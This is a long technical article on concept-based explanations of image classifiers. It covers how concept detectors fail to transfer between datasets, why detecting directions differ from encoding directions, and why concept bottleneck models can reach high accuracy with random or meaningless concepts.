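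The researchers then tried Network Dissection, which names each neuron after the concept whose labelled image regions overlap most with the regions where the neuron is most active. They named 123 neurons once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. The number that received very different names is given as 60 in the paper's main text and 69 in its appendix. One neuron was named *pool table* with ADE20k and *horse* with Pascal. Others got similar names, such as *plant* and *potted plant*.

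Some neurons may respond to both pool tables and horses. To test this, Ramaswamy and colleagues also scored each neuron for the concept assigned to it using the other dataset, and only 7 of the 69 reached the usual threshold for both concepts. This test is weak because the datasets use different vocabularies. ADE20k labels a bus "autobus", and every neuron on their list labeled *bus* using Pascal scores exactly zero for *bus* on ADE20k, presumably because no ADE20k image carries that label.

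The third comparison is the closest to CCE. It used two linear detectors for each of 32 concepts, one fitted on ADE20k and the other on Pascal, both at the classifier's penultimate layer. Their quality was measured by the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher value to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The detectors averaged 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, so most of them worked well.

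Yet the two vectors for the same concept were typically barely more similar than two random directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged about 0.087 across the 32 published values (the paper's text gives 0.078). The layer has 512 entries, and two random directions in a space of that size have a similarity between −0.09 and 0.09 about 95% of the time. The most similar pair was *ceiling*, at 0.27. The two *sofa* detectors had a similarity of −0.01, even though their AUCs were 0.96 and 0.91.

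Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that such explanations are valid only for images that resemble the concept dataset. Their experiment does not establish this for detection, because they tested each detector on the dataset it came from and did not report how well the ADE20k sofa detector finds sofas in Pascal. Two detectors can point in different directions and still agree on most images.

The result is more worrying for counterfactuals because CCE adds a sofa by moving the activation along the sofa vector. Two analysts using different concept datasets would make nearly unrelated changes to the same activation, both labelled "sofa", and could explain the same mistake differently.

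A high AUC would also not be enough for CCE, even if someone had measured it across datasets. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the images, while CCE uses the sign of the reading to decide whether a concept is present. In the earlier dog example, the new camera raised every *snow* reading equally. This would not change the AUC within the new pictures, even though the detector now finds snow in pictures of carpets. Detectors for harmful requests to language models have this problem in practice. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a decision threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the detectors flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

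### The other half of a concept dataset

People who collect a concept dataset usually take more care over the images that show the concept than over those that don't, although both matter equally. Suppose a layer has two entries that roughly measure how much a scene looks like an interior and how much upholstery it contains. Photographs of sofas have an average activation of (3, 2). One analyst takes her negative examples from street scenes, which average (0, 0), while a colleague takes his from rooms without sofas, which average (3, 0).

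Both use the simplest kind of linear detector. Its vector *v* is the average of the positives minus the average of the negatives, and its boundary lies halfway between the two averages. Her detector has *v* = (3, 2) and detects a sofa when *v* · *z* is above 6.5. His has *v* = (0, 2) and a threshold of 2. Each detector separates its own two averages. But hers gives an empty room at (3, 0) a value of 9, so it will detect sofas in rooms that have none. His gives a street scene a value of 0, which is correct, although he trained it without any street scenes.

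Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the expected vector of such a detector is exactly the difference between the two true averages, so any change in the negatives carries over to it in full. They warn that concept vectors can depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary" choice of non-concept examples. Collecting more of the same negatives doesn't remove this dependence. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, find that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, so four times as many examples halve the typical scatter. With more street scenes, the first analyst would get a steadier vector that still detects sofas in empty rooms. Refitting a vector with fresh random negatives, as Kim and colleagues do, has the same limitation if every draw comes from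 the same pool.

A poor choice of negatives can also produce similar vectors for opposite concepts. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) fitted detectors for dermatological concepts such as *regular vascular structures* and *irregular vascular structures*. When the negatives were images labelled "absent", both concepts in a pair had the same negatives, and their vectors were often more similar to each other than to any others. The detectors may have learned mainly that some structure was present. Random negatives removed the similarity, but the detectors were then only 50% to 65% accurate. The researchers concluded that they could not interpret either set of vectors.

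### Concepts that are harder than the class

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the bathtub" suggests that the classifier recognises the bathtub first and uses it to recognise the bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether concepts such as bathtubs are easier for networks to recognise than classes such as bathrooms, and found that they mostly are not. They used average precision, which is high when the images a detector ranks highest contain the concept, and adjusted it as if every concept and class appeared in 1 of 365 images. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. *Bathroom* scored 43%, and the five most important concepts in one method's explanation of it all scored lower, ranging from 40% for *toilet* to 10% for *screen door*, with *bathtub* at 11%.

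A detector can have respectable accuracy on a balanced test set but very low precision when its concept is rare. If a detector finds 80% of the images with a concept and wrongly flags 20% of those without it, its accuracy is 80% on a test set where half of the images contain the concept, such as CCE uses. If only 1 image in 365 contains the concept, the same detector will raise about 91 false alarms for every correct detection, so only about 1% of its detections are right. A developer who runs many such detectors on ordinary photographs will therefore get a large number of false detections.

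On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the gap was even wider, with a median of 2.3% for concepts and 66% for species. Faulty labels may explain some of it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) points out that CUB gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so a bird photographed from behind can be labelled as having a striped breast even though its breast isn't visible.

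Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can't be correct unless its concepts are easy to learn, and recommend using only concepts that are easier than the class. This seems too strict, because a classifier can combine several weak cues into a strong one. If three independent cues are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time, so every cue is harder than the class it supports. The comparison also favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise the scenes, while the concept detectors were linear classifiers on top of a network trained for something else, some with little more than ten positive examples. A low score is still a good reason to distrust a particular detector, especially on unfamiliar images, but it doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the concept.

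### How many concepts a reader can use

The same paper also reports an experiment with 125 participants, recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. They looked at photographs and ticked the concepts they saw. The interface used the ticks to calculate a score for each of four scenes, and the highest score indicated what the classifier had predicted. The researchers chose photographs for which perfect ticking would always give the right answer. A separate group saw ten example images per scene instead of concepts.

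| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Classifier's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17 s | 72% | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 28 s | 61% | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 46 s | 57% | 64% |
| Example images | 12 s | – | 60% |

Participants took longer and missed more concepts as the list grew, although their predictions hardly got worse. When offered explanations of different lengths, with longer ones matching the classifier more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using at most 32. This limit mainly reflects what people say they want, since nobody had to work with a longer list. The small advantage over example images could easily be due to chance, because most groups had only 25 people.

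The limit applies to the explanation a person reads, so CCE can search 168 concepts as long as it reports only a few. Canizales and colleagues later checked their own explanations against this limit and found that most contain eight concepts or fewer.

Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts in two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, people told two species of sparrow apart. They were right 73% of the time without help, 79% when they saw a model's answer, and 82% when they also saw which concepts the model had detected. Only the last figure was significantly better than no help. In the other study, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and the concepts, such as *time pressure*, were more subjective. Overall, showing the concepts with the answer was not significantly better than showing the answer alone. The researchers conclude that concepts help most when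 people can easily check them, which also gives a reader some chance of noticing that a detector is wrong.

### Detectors that never saw their concept

Readers can't check what a detector has learned just from its name, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a simple way to show how little its accuracy reveals. They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and 148 objects from Broden. For *horse*, the procedure runs as follows:

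1. Fit an ordinary detector on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on further images without horses, and collect 50 that it mistakes for horse images.
3. Fit a second detector that treats these 50 mistakes as its positive examples, and ordinary images without horses as its negatives.
4. Test both detectors on the same new images, 100 with horses and 100 without.

The second detector was trained without any images of horses. It has learned to recognise whatever caused the first detector's errors, perhaps grass and fences. Across the 148 objects, detectors of this kind averaged 74% accuracy, which would pass CCE's threshold of 70%. Ordinary detectors averaged 81%.

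The two vectors for the same object were also fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary vectors for *sink* and *toilet*, two objects that often appear in the same rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as a sign that much of ordinary detectors' accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

The accuracy figure shows convincingly that a detector can reach 74% without a single example of its concept. The similarity is weaker evidence about ordinary detectors. The first detector selected the 50 mistakes, so they all lie on the positive side of its boundary, and a second detector fitted to them will tend to point the same way whatever the first one has learned. Some of the mistakes also have more in common with the concept than a background does. The false positives for *dog* suggest a detector that responds to animals in general, and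 features such as fur and legs are part of a dog, whereas a road is not part of a car.

The same researchers also used pictures of dogs to calculate the *dog* vector's TCAV score for each of the 1,000 classes the network can predict, 117 of which are dog breeds. The breeds scored about 0.7, while most other classes stayed near 0.5. So the vector does contain some information about dogs, mixed with other things.

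One can try to take the other things out. If *v* is the ordinary vector and *u* the one trained on mistakes, both of length one, then

*v* − (*u* · *v*) *u*

is the part of *v* that is at right angles to *u*. The researchers generated synthetic images that strongly activate each vector. For *car*, the images for the ordinary vector contained patches of vegetation and road, which became much fainter after the subtraction. It is a blunt tool, since anything that real cars share with the false positives disappears too. The obvious alternative is to add the false positives to the negative examples and fit the detector again, and the researchers leave open which of the two works better.

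### Three checks beyond accuracy

The same paper proposes three measures of what it calls alignment, the degree to which a vector captures the intended concept. The first, hard accuracy, is the detector's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random images that don't contain the concept. For example, a horse might appear in a kitchen, and a detector that relies on pasture to recognize horses should then fail.

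The segmentation score uses the object outlines that Broden provides. A linear detector's value is a sum of contributions from positions in the image, and the score is the share of the positive contributions that comes from inside the outline. If a *horse* detector's positive contributions total 2 from the horse and 8 from the field around it, the score is 0.2.

The last measure is robustness to augmentation, meaning changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If a change moves the activation by Δ*z*, the robustness is

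1 − |*v* · Δ*z*| / ‖Δ*z*‖

averaged over the images, where ‖Δ*z*‖ is the length of the move. For example, if flipping an image moves its activation by 10 units but changes the detector's value by only 0.2, the robustness is 0.98.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared five ways of fitting a detector. The ordinary detector is a linear classifier. The difference of averages is the method from the sofa example. A segmentation detector learns to reproduce the object's outline, position by position. A mixed detector averages the ordinary and segmentation vectors, and a joint detector learns classification and segmentation at once. Each method has a usual version, which can weight the same feature differently at different positions in the image, and a pooled version, which first adds up each feature over all positions.

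| Detector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of averages | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Difference of averages, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
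| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Mixed, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |
| Joint | 0.815 | 0.544 | 0.147 | 0.961 |
| Joint, pooled | 0.821 | 0.547 | 0.152 | 0.956 |

The ordinary detector's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, which is the most striking result, since guessing would give 50%. Segmentation detectors did best on the new backgrounds, but even the better version reached only 61% there, and it was 12 points worse than the pooled ordinary detector on normal images. The pooled mixed detector is a reasonable compromise because it matched the best accuracy on normal images and was 3.5 points more accurate on hard images than the usual ordinary detector.

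Pooling improved accuracy and hard accuracy for all five types, perhaps partly because it removes some shortcuts. Several detectors for *building* relied on a feature in the upper corners of the image, probably a sign of open sky, and pooled detectors relied on it much less. CCE already has this advantage because ResNet18 averages over positions before its penultimate layer.

The ordinary and segmentation detectors improved with more examples, but the difference of averages did well with few examples and then stopped improving. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, grass contributes almost as much to the average as if all 100 did, while a classifier can adjust its boundary to account for the one horse that doesn't.

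Hard accuracy is the closest of the three measures to a test of transfer, because it breaks the correlation between an object and its surroundings. It probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. A horse pasted into a kitchen is a strange picture, and that strangeness alone may change the network's activations. The test also includes objects that fill as little as 1% of the image, and pasting one of those into a new background changes almost every pixel.

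The other two scores are useful mainly for comparing detectors. A segmentation score of 0.16 would be poor for an object that fills half the picture but good for one that fills a fiftieth. A random vector would have a robustness close to 1, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to almost any change, so high robustness is informative only if the detector is also accurate. The segmentation score and the segmentation detectors need objects with outlines, so they cannot be used for *blurriness* or *greenness*, which are both in CCE's bank.

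Detectors trained on far more than a hundred images can have the same problem. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) examines concept bottleneck models, which learn to score their concepts from large labelled collections. It too measures how much of the evidence for a concept lies in the right region of the image, and finds that share consistently low, even in models with high concept accuracy. The benchmark also includes a more direct test, which uses synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute replaces another. A good model should report the new attribute and stop reporting the old one. A detector that has learned the whole bird rather than its red breast will keep reporting a red breast after it has been replaced.

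### Before reusing a detector

Before fitting anything, an analyst can check whether the concept dataset resembles the model's training data. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a test that needs no concept labels. They record the model's predictions on the candidate images, then reset its last layer and retrain it to reproduce those predictions from the candidate images alone. Images unlike the original training data give the new layer too little to learn from. For the scene classifier, the new layer matched the old predictions on 64% of Pascal's images and 76% of ADE20k's, compared with 89% for a bird classifier tested on CUB, the kind of data it was trained on. Pascal has half as many images as ADE20k, which may explain part of its lower result. If a detector will be used on a new target domain, the concept dataset's resemblance to that domain also matters, but this test doesn't measure it.

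An analyst should look at the images her detector wrongly flags. If the false positives for *car* are all empty roads, the detector is using roads as a shortcut, and she can add empty roads to the negatives. She can also refit the detector with negatives from a different source and see whether its readings on the target images change. Nicolson and colleagues also recommend fitting the detector at several layers, since the answer can depend on the layer. Their detectors for *striped* were more than 96% accurate at every layer they tested in an ImageNet network. At the penultimate layer tested, stripes seemed to make the classes *tiger* and *leopard* more likely, but at earlier layers they seemed to make no difference.

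She still needs labelled images from the target domain, but a small number is enough if she chooses them well. To test a *dog* detector that may have learned snow, she needs pictures of dogs in snow, dogs elsewhere, snow without dogs, and neither, and she should measure accuracy separately for each group. A detector that responds only to snow will misclassify every picture in the second and third groups, but its overall accuracy can still be high if such pictures are rare. If a detector classifies 80% of the 50 pictures in a group correctly, its true accuracy for that group is probably between 67% and 89%. That range is too wide to rank two good detectors, but easily narrow enough to identify one that has learned the wrong concept. She can also use these pictures to check whether the readings have all shifted together, in which case she can move the threshold and keep the vector.

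## The direction that detects a concept and the direction that adds it

Even a snow detector that is never wrong can lead to a false counterfactual, because CCE uses the detector's vector *v* both to measure snow and to add it, and a good direction for measuring snow can be a poor one for adding it.

A layer with two entries is enough to show this. Let *s* be the amount of snow in a photograph and *n* the amount of daylight, and suppose the network encodes them as

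*z* = *s* × (1, 0) + *n* × (1, 1)

Snow raises only the first entry, while daylight raises both. Daylight is a distractor, meaning something that changes the activation but isn't the concept being detected. To measure snow, the detector has to cancel out the daylight. The direction *v* = (1, −1) does this exactly, since *v* · *z* = (*s* + *n*) − *n* = *s*.

A photograph of a bare field with one unit of daylight has the activation (1, 1), and the detector's value is correctly 0. Adding one unit of real snow would change the activation to (2, 1). If the analyst instead moves along *v* until the detector's value is 1, she reaches (1.5, 0.5), the activation of a picture with one unit of snow but only half the daylight. The detector's value is 1 in both cases, so she can't tell from it that the daylight has changed.

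Suppose a classifier labels a picture "day" if the second entry is above 0.7. Snow doesn't change that entry, but moving along *v* lowers it to 0.5 and changes the label to "night". The resulting explanation, that the classifier would have labeled the field "night" if it had been snowy, is false.

The effect can even have the wrong sign. If the score for "ski resort" is *z*₁ + 2*z*₂, real snow raises it from 3 to 4, but moving along *v* lowers it to 2.5. This is one way a direction could detect a concept well but suppress it when added, a pattern that Torop and colleagues observed in language models.

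### From the detecting direction to the encoding direction

Neuroscientists had this problem before computer-vision researchers did. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses the same two-entry example, with a brain signal in place of snow and the heartbeat in place of daylight. One sensor picks up both signals and the other picks up only the heartbeat, yet the best detector gives the two sensors equally large weights. A surgeon who assumed that large weights show where a brain function is located might cut in the wrong place.

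They call the detecting direction a filter and the encoding direction a pattern. The filter is the list of weights that extracts the signal from the data, and the pattern is the list of changes that the signal causes in the data. For a single linear detector *v*, the pattern is

*a* = Σ*v* / (*v* · Σ*v*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how strongly each pair of entries varies together. Put differently, each entry of *a* is the average change in that entry of the activation when the detector's value rises by one.

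In the snow example, suppose *s* and *n* vary independently, each with variance 1. Then Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so Σ*v* = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The denominator is 1, so the formula returns the true encoding direction, (1, 0). It would return the same direction if daylight varied ten times as much.

The conversion needs no labels beyond those used to fit the detector, but it can't fix a detector that has learned the wrong concept. If a "horse" detector responds to pasture, the conversion yields the pattern for pasture. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise considering the detector's accuracy when judging a pattern.

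They tested the formula on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each, in which a strong distractor partly overlapped with the signal. The patterns had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. The filters had a correlation of only 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the fitting method, and consistently had large weights in an area that contained the distractor but no signal. These weights were necessary to cancel the distractor, so they were not fitting errors.

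The two directions are guaranteed to be the same only if activations vary equally in all directions and independently along each, which *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls isotropic. The same paper notes that the difference also matters when removing a concept. In the snow example, removing the part of the activation along *v* leaves *n* + *s*/2 in both entries. The old detector's value is now 0, but the activation still depends on the snow. Removing the part along (1, 0) instead leaves (0, *n*), which does not depend on the snow.

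### Pattern-based concept vectors

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied this idea to concept activation vectors (CAVs). An ordinary CAV comes from predicting the concept label from the activation. They instead predict each entry of the activation from the label. When the label is either "present" or "absent", the result is the difference of averages from the sofa example.

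In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' comparison, which mostly concerned detection, this vector detected concepts slightly less well than an ordinary classifier. That is consistent with the advice of Pahde and colleagues, who recommend ordinary classifiers for deciding whether a concept is present and patterns for representing the direction in which the concept changes the activation.

Checking the directions required concepts that could be added and removed at will. The experiments used timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-lesion dataset, extra brightness in 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated cartoon birds whose species depends on a single body part. Running the same picture through the network with and without the concept gives the true change in activation. In a VGG16 network, the pattern was closer to this change than the ordinary CAV at all 13 convolutional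 layers on all three datasets. The ordinary CAV, however, was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

The bird networks also provided a test of Kim and colleagues' TCAV score. A score of 0.5 means no consistent influence, which would be wrong here because only one body part identifies each species. The pattern gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, while ordinary CAVs did so only in ResNet18.

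In a harder test, the researchers used the vectors to repair a network. They trained it further with a penalty on the sensitivity of its output to changes along the concept vector, so that it would stop relying on the timestamp or the brightness. They then measured its accuracy on test pictures that all contained the planted feature. Each row of the table compares the pattern with the best of four ordinary CAVs.

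| Network and planted feature | Before repair | Best ordinary CAV | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The pattern did best in three of the four cases, but using it to repair ResNet18's reliance on timestamps lowered the network's accuracy on clean pictures from 0.84 to 0.76, while the ordinary CAVs lowered it by at most 0.02. Part of what the pattern removed was apparently useful for recognising skin cancer. With real band-aids instead of planted timestamps, the pattern did not improve accuracy in either network, though neither had relied on band-aids much.

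### Learning both directions at once

A pattern in this form requires labelled examples. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) looks for both directions without labelled examples, using "decoding" to mean detecting. It works with the last convolutional layer, which produces a separate activation for each patch of the image.

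The method first groups the patches, with a linear detector for each group. Training favours solutions in which most patches each belong to very few groups, each detector separates its group from the other patches by a wide margin, and no group contains almost none or almost all of the patches.

The researchers then compute each detector's encoding direction with Haufe and colleagues' formula, but apply it only to patches in which the detector finds the concept. A patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so across all patches the formula would mix "more car" with "less tree". They assume that among car patches, the amount of car varies independently of everything else. Training also pushes each detector to be perpendicular to the encoding directions of the other concepts, so that adding a tree doesn't change the reading for *car*.

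A final condition links the directions to the network's predictions. The method shifts the patches of an image to a point on every detector's decision boundary, and rewards directions that make the network's prediction as uncertain as possible after the shift. In one version, the shift may only use the encoding directions. After training, Network Dissection names the pairs by comparing the detectors with Broden's labels.

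On synthetic data with three concepts and two distractors, the method recovered the encoding directions perfectly. Real networks have no true direction to compare with, so as a substitute the researchers took images with a concept, gradually altered the pixels to increase the detector's value, and recorded the direction in which the activations moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the learned encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that direction. This is high for a space with hundreds of dimensions, but the altered images look like hallucinations, so the test doesn't show how the activations would change in an ordinary photograph.

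The detectors have high precision but low recall. For a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, on average 81% of the patches a detector flagged contained its concept, but the detector flagged only 20% of the patches that contained the concept. Detectors trained with labels reached 84% precision and 60% recall. Several pairs of directions often share a concept name, and each pair seems to cover some of the cases, so "building" may refer to more than one direction.

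A small experiment with chess pieces gives the clearest comparison of the two directions. The researchers trained a network to tell bishops, knights and rooks apart, and put the word "rook" in the corner of half the rook pictures. When they added the word to every test picture, the network classified them all as rooks, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 34%. The method found a detector for the word without being given any information about it. Subtracting the matching encoding direction wherever the detector found the word raised accuracy to 65% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by only one point. Subtracting the detecting direction instead brought no improvement. However, the researchers had chosen the step size to suit the encoding direction, so the detecting direction might have done better with a different step size.

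### The driveway

The same paper uses the pairs for a counterfactual explanation. The two directions have separate jobs, which in simplified form are

*z*′ = *z* + (target − *v* · *z*) × *a*

The detecting direction *v* measures how much of the concept a patch contains. Moving the patch's activation along the encoding direction *a* changes that amount to a target value, such as the average among patches that show the concept. In the snow example, with a target of 1, the bare field's activation changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1), as it would with real snow.

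The scene classifier recognised a photograph as a driveway with 69% confidence. Doumanoglou and colleagues asked what it would have predicted with a building in place of the road, and with an airplane in place of the building. For each replacement, they removed the old concept from its patches and then added the new one.

| Replacement | After removal | After addition |
|---|---|---|
| Road → building | driveway, 30.5% | outdoor apartment building, 22% |
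| Building → airplane | driveway, 70.4% | runway, 57% |

Removing the road more than halved the confidence in "driveway", while removing the building slightly increased it, so the classifier relied on the road and hardly on the building. Editing individual patches is also a more specific test than CCE, which adds or removes a concept in the image as a whole.

All the answers are plausible, but they come from a single photograph, and a person would have guessed them without looking inside the network. The researchers did not repeat the edit with the detecting directions or compare it with a real picture of an airplane at the end of a driveway. The chess experiment is therefore better evidence that the distinction matters.

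### What may stay the same in a new domain

None of the image studies compared patterns from two different concept datasets, so the following point about transfer is an inference from the formulas. A detecting direction has to cancel the distractors in its concept dataset, so the best detector changes if another dataset has different distractors, even if the network encodes the concept in the same way.

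Suppose snow again raises only the first entry, by 4 units, and half of the pictures contain it. In the source domain, the distractor moves the activation along (1, 1), as daylight did. In the target domain, a different distractor, perhaps fog, moves it along (1, −1). Both distractors have a standard deviation of 3, and each entry has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best detecting direction is then (1, −0.9) in the source domain and (1, 0.9) in the target domain. Their cosine similarity is 0.10, although the encoding direction is (1, 0) in both domains.

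| Direction used as a detector | Accuracy in source domain | Accuracy in target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Best for source, (1, −0.9) | 93% | 63% |
| Best for target, (1, 0.9) | 63% | 93% |
| Encoding direction, (1, 0) | 74% | 74% |

This could explain why Ramaswamy and colleagues found nearly unrelated vectors for the same concept in ADE20k and Pascal. If so, the patterns for the two datasets should be much more similar than the detectors, which would be easy to check.

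The encoding direction is a mediocre detector in both domains, but an analyst can use it to build a good one. Haufe and colleagues note that their formula also works in reverse, so she can estimate the pattern *a* on labelled source data, measure the covariance matrix Σ on unlabelled target data, and compute the new detecting direction as Σ⁻¹*a*. In the example, this gives (1, 0.9) and restores the accuracy to 93%. She may still need some labelled target images to set the threshold, and estimating a reliable covariance matrix for a layer with 512 entries takes many more than 512 images.

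Brain recordings offer some support for this. Haufe and colleagues often got considerably different filters from the same person in the same session, while the patterns stayed relatively stable. For image networks, a stable encoding direction is still an assumption. Even with fixed weights, snow in a pencil drawing may change the activation differently from snow in a photograph.

### When the pattern is wrong too

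The pattern is robust to distractors that vary independently of the concept. It fails when they occur together. Suppose that pictures with one unit of snow also have half a unit more daylight on average, because people prefer to photograph snow in the sun. The difference of averages is then

(1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5)

and anyone who adds this vector adds sunshine along with the snow. The detector (1, −1) still measures snow perfectly, so in this case the pattern fails where the detector doesn't. A pattern from sunny ski slopes would also carry the sunshine into a new domain where snow and sun have nothing to do with each other.

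Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) showed this effect in celebrity portraits in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. When they added the pattern for *necktie* to an image generator's internal code, the people in the new portraits wore neckties, but some also had moustaches and glasses that weren't there before. Removing a concept caused similar damage. When a planted timestamp often appeared with a white box, subtracting the timestamp's pattern made a hair-colour classifier slightly more accurate on pictures with timestamps but much less accurate on clean ones.

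To fix this, they fit all the concept vectors together and penalize any pair that isn't perpendicular. The new *necktie* vector added a necktie without also adding a moustache, and the repaired classifier did well on both kinds of pictures. On the whole, the vectors separated pictures with and without their concepts almost as well as before, though some, such as *young*, got worse.

However, a network may not encode different concepts at right angles. In the snow example, the true directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so making them perpendicular would make at least one of them wrong. The penalty is safer for concepts that are similar only because of how the pictures were collected.

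Breaking the correlation in the data is better where possible. If timestamps appear mostly on melanomas, comparing all pictures with and without timestamps mixes the timestamp with the cancer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) therefore recommends taking both groups from the same class, in this case melanomas with and without a timestamp. *ConceptBasis* (2026) instead predicts the activations from all concept labels at once, so that the vector for *airplane* doesn't also include the sky. With labels for both snow and daylight, this would recover (1, 0) in the example. This method can only correct for labelled concepts, and it needs some pictures in which the two concepts don't occur together.

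## A synthetic test in which the true concepts are known

For photographs, nobody knows exactly which concepts a network has learned or how it encodes them, so most tests of pretrained detectors rely on indirect evidence. Schmalwasser and colleagues avoided this problem with computer-generated images of coloured shapes, in which the colour, shape and texture of every object are known. They tested the detectors as parts of concept bottleneck models, which first score named concepts and then predict the class from those scores alone.

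### Models that predict through concepts

A bottleneck model for birds might score a photograph for *yellow belly* and *black crown*, then combine the scores using a different set of weights for each species. This makes it easy to compute a counterfactual by raising the *black crown* score, combining the scores again and checking whether the predicted species changes. But the result is only meaningful if the *black crown* score really measures black crowns.

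The original bottleneck models learn from images with both class and concept labels, which few datasets offer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues developed the post-hoc version, which turns a trained network into a bottleneck model. They freeze the network and fit one vector *v* per concept on images from other datasets. For everyday images, they used the same 170 concepts as CCE, with 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. An image's score for a concept is *v* · *z* divided by the squared length of *v*, without the constant *b* that an ordinary detector adds. Finally, they train a linear layer to predict the class from the scores, with a penalty that favours small weights and few concepts.

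Restricting a network to concepts reduces its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten everyday classes, accuracy fell from 89% to 78%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred finer classes, it fell from 70% to 52%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that the 170 concepts were not enough to tell such similar classes apart. They recovered most of the loss by adding a second linear layer that works directly on the activations, but this layer bypasses the concepts, so the concepts explain only part of the prediction.

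Midavaine, Go and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, generally reproduced the accuracy results, but not the claim that people can improve such a model by editing its concept weights. Editing should work if the concept scores measure what their names suggest, but it could also fail for other reasons.

### High accuracy from meaningless concepts

A bottleneck model can have good class accuracy without good concepts, even though it bases its predictions only on those concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this by replacing the concept vectors with random ones and training only the final layer. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose steadily with the number of random vectors and approached that of the unrestricted network. Models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random vectors.

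A layer with two entries shows why. Suppose the best score for "sparrow" is 2*z*₁ − *z*₂, and that somebody has given the names *beak* and *wing* to two arbitrary combinations of the entries:

*beak* = *z*₁ + *z*₂

*wing* = *z*₁ − *z*₂

The final layer can then use 0.5 × *beak* + 1.5 × *wing*, which equals 2*z*₁ − *z*₂ for every picture. The model classifies sparrows as well as before. Its weights suggest that it relies mainly on wings, although neither score is related to birds' bodies.

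The same trick works in larger layers if there are enough scores. If all activations lie in a flat subspace with *m* dimensions, *m* random vectors are almost always enough to recover them exactly. Activations in real networks seem to lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer has entries. In that case, the number of random vectors needed to preserve the distances between activations grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface, but only with the logarithm of the number of entries. A few hundred meaningless scores can therefore contain most of the information in a layer with thousands of entries. Scores from a smaller concept bank can contain less of it.

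Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) made the same point in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, using words as the concepts. Their models use one linear layer to compute concept scores from activations and another to compute class scores from the concept scores. Two successive linear layers are equivalent to a single one, so the concepts need not constrain the result. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, such a model classified more than 85% of pictures correctly with a vocabulary taken from an article on Roman law, and did equally well with random strings of letters.

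As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the part of the model that computes the concept scores. Accuracy with random strings then fell by about 25 points, to about 60%, compared with 85% for sensible concepts. Guessing would give only 1%, so accuracy is still not a reliable test of the concepts, although the change makes it more sensitive to which ones are chosen.

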